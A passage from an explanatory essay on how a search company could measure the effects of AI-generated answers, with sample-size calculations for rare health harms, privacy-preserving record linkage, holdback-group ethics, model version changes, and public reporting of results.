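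National websites have readers in every area, so the rollout can show how many visits they lose but not whether they publish less as a result. To find that out, researchers would have to follow websites for several years and compare countries with different launch dates. Even local websites may not cut back within six months, and the comparison ends once the later areas have the answers.

### The sample size for a rare harm

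Suppose that 1.0 in 10,000 users a year go to hospital after mixing medicines, and that generated answers raise this to 1.2. Nobody would notice such a change among their own patients or friends, but among 2.5 billion users it would mean 50,000 more people going to hospital every year (2.5 billion × 0.2 / 10,000).

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is about

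*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.00022 / 0.00002², or about 4.3 million people per group. Groups of that size would have about 430 and 520 cases. Groups a hundredth as large would have an expected 4 and 5 cases, and random variation would easily obscure the difference.

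| Rise per 10,000 users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 1.0 to 1.2 | 4.3 million |
| From 1.0 to 1.5 | 785,000 |
| From 1.0 to 2.0 | 235,000 |

A given relative rise is much easier to detect in a common event than in a rare one. In Beasley's drug safety example, published by INHN (a network for the history of psychiatric drugs), detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes 87,851 people per group.

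A panel large enough to measure clicks is far too small to detect such a harm. The two main groups in Agarwal and Sen's experiment had 770 people combined, who would have about one such hospital admission every 12 years, so finding no cases would be no evidence of safety. Even an outside panel with 100,000 people per group could reliably detect only a rise to about 2.7 per 10,000. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a test on the search engine of the Chinese app WeChat with about 667,000 people per group, enough to detect a rise to about 1.55 per 10,000.

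A large search company could detect the smaller rise. For Google, 4.3 million people are fewer than two in every 1,000 users of AI Overviews. The invented company is much smaller, but it can compare its holdback group with all its other users. That comparison group is so large that a holdback group of about 2.1 million is enough. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, estimates that Google's news test was of a similar size, removing press content for about 2 million people.

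The planned 2.5 million people raise the chance of detection to about 87%, which leaves some room for dropouts but not enough to offset errors in the records. If hospitals wrongly recorded this type of admission for another 1 in 10,000 people in each group, the rates would rise to 2.0 and 2.2 per 10,000, and two equal groups would need 8.2 million people each.

### Privacy and outcomes outside the company's view

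Neither search companies nor hospitals know both who gets generated answers and who goes to hospital. This is a common problem in studying AI. For most types of harm, there are no public figures on how many people use a system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

A national statistics office could link the search company's records to the health service's. The company would send it a list of account holders and their groups, the health service would send the relevant admissions, and the office would publish only the number of people and cases in each group. Because the company assigned the groups at random, the office wouldn't need to see anyone's searches to compare them.

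People might still reasonably object to having their account matched with their medical records. If only 20% of each group agreed, the chance of detecting the rise from 1.0 to 1.2 would fall from 87% to 28%. For that chance to be at least 80%, about 83% would have to agree. Asking for consent before assigning people to groups would keep the groups comparable, but it wouldn't replace the people who declined.

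The regional rollout makes it possible to study admissions without matching accounts, because hospitals can count cases in the early and later areas. An average area would have about 42 cases in six months, and chance alone makes a count of that size vary by about 15%. If local differences bring the variation to 20%, 30 early areas and 30 later ones are enough to detect a rise of about 14%. The rise in this example would be about 19%, because 5% of users in the early areas get no AI answers. The counts would also include harm to people who followed a relative's advice without searching themselves, but not harm that takes longer than six months to appear.

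### Withholding answers and showing risky ones

In February 2025, a Paris court suspended Google's plan to include 1% of its French users in the news test, as the Press Council of South Africa reports in *Paris court suspends Google test limiting users' news access*. According to the Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism and Liberty Welcomes French Court's Decision*, the court found the test "likely to seriously infringe on citizens' right of access to press content".

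That objection applies less to a holdback group for generated answers. Its members keep every link and lose only the company's own summary, which nobody in the country had before the launch. Still, some may need the summary, for instance because they have difficulty reading. The company could let anyone who asks turn the answers on, and still count those people in their original group. If 10% of the group turned them on, the measured effect would shrink by 10%, and the assessment would need about 23% more people to detect it.

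Showing people a risky feature is a more serious problem than withholding it from a holdback group. If the answers caused 0.2 extra admissions per 10,000 users a year, they would cause 950 a year among the 47.5 million people who have them, and the holdback group would avoid 50. If the answers instead prevented admissions at the same rate, the holdback group would have 50 a year that it could have avoided. Keeping a holdback group therefore puts far fewer people at risk than launching a harmful feature, so a company that doesn't yet know the effect can justify keeping one.

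The company should set the conditions for stopping before it starts. An independent panel of doctors would review the error figures each month and could halt answers on a subject without waiting for hospital data, which would take too long. In task tests, researchers could use wrong answers that the system had produced, as long as they corrected them immediately afterwards. They should not plant errors in live searches.

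News Media Europe complained that Google gave no notice of its test. The invented company could announce the assessment publicly and let people opt out, without telling participants which group they are in.

### Changing models and cost

A search engine may change its model several times in 18 months. The holdback comparison then measures the effect of all those versions together, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If the answers lowered accuracy by 4 points in the first half of the year and raised it by 2 in the second, the average would be a loss of 1 point, even though the current version improves accuracy.

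The company can reduce this problem by recording which version produced each answer and repeating the task tests every quarter. After each major change, it could keep a random 1% of users on the old version for four weeks to measure how the new version changes clicks, errors and test scores. This comparison wouldn't show the effect on rare harms, so the yearly figure for hospital admissions would still reflect whichever versions people used that year.

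Long tests are expensive. The two on WeChat Search were the only long tests of a single feature that the company ran in the period studied. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies often run such tests for a long time without learning anything, and recommends them only when the company knows what it wants to find out. This is a good reason to write the plan first, but it does little to justify not testing a feature that affects millions of people's health decisions.

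The human work is affordable for a company of this size. If two experts review each of 2,000 answers a month, at 15 minutes per review, that comes to 1,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. The larger cost may be lost business from the holdback group, but Facebook has gone without most advertising income from 0.5% of its users for years. A small search company couldn't do all of this, but it could still run the task tests and the expert review, which don't need millions of users.

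### When to repeat the assessment, and how outsiders can check it

Repeating everything after each small change would be impractical, so the company should decide in advance which changes require which parts.

| Change | Parts to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new way of choosing sources | Expert review and task tests |
| Answers for minors or in a new language | Tests with those groups, before the launch |
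| The trigger rate for a subject rises by 10 percentage points | Expert review of that subject |
| Many websites withdraw their content | Expert review of answers and sources, and visits to websites |
| A new step after the answer, such as follow-up questions or purchases | The whole assessment, with a new holdback group |

Numerical limits would make the duty clearer than the Digital Services Act's undefined "critical impact" does. Under the third rule, the jump in Google's rate for Covid queries would have triggered a review, whatever caused the jump. A serious incident should also trigger a review if the answer could have reached many people.

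Outsiders can't judge the results from a summary. Google had Coalfire check the news test afterwards, and Liu's (2025) *Our experiment on the value of European news content* says Coalfire confirmed the setup and calculations. But that doesn't answer News Media Europe's objection that Google had chosen the criteria itself. The published report also contains screenshots with figures blacked out.

For the invented launch, the company should therefore publicly register its outcomes, group sizes and stopping rules before it begins, and explain any later changes. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* also asks researchers to state the evidence connecting a platform's own measures to people's welfare. For example, a company that reports fewer repeated searches would have to show that people who search less often are also right more often.

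When the test ends, the company should publish the number of people and events in each group, the response rates, the dates of every model change, and all results, including those that show no effect. Approved researchers would also need the sampled answers with their sources, the experts' judgments and the code. Searches can reveal who made them, so researchers should work with this data on a secure system. The European Board for Digital Services states that companies must publish the assessments they make before launching new functions, as well as their yearly ones.

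Independent researchers can check some of the results with their own data. For example, a few hundred people with a browser extension are enough to measure clicks. If the company reported that generated answers reduced clicks by 5% and an outside panel found 40%, regulators would have good reason to question its other figures too.
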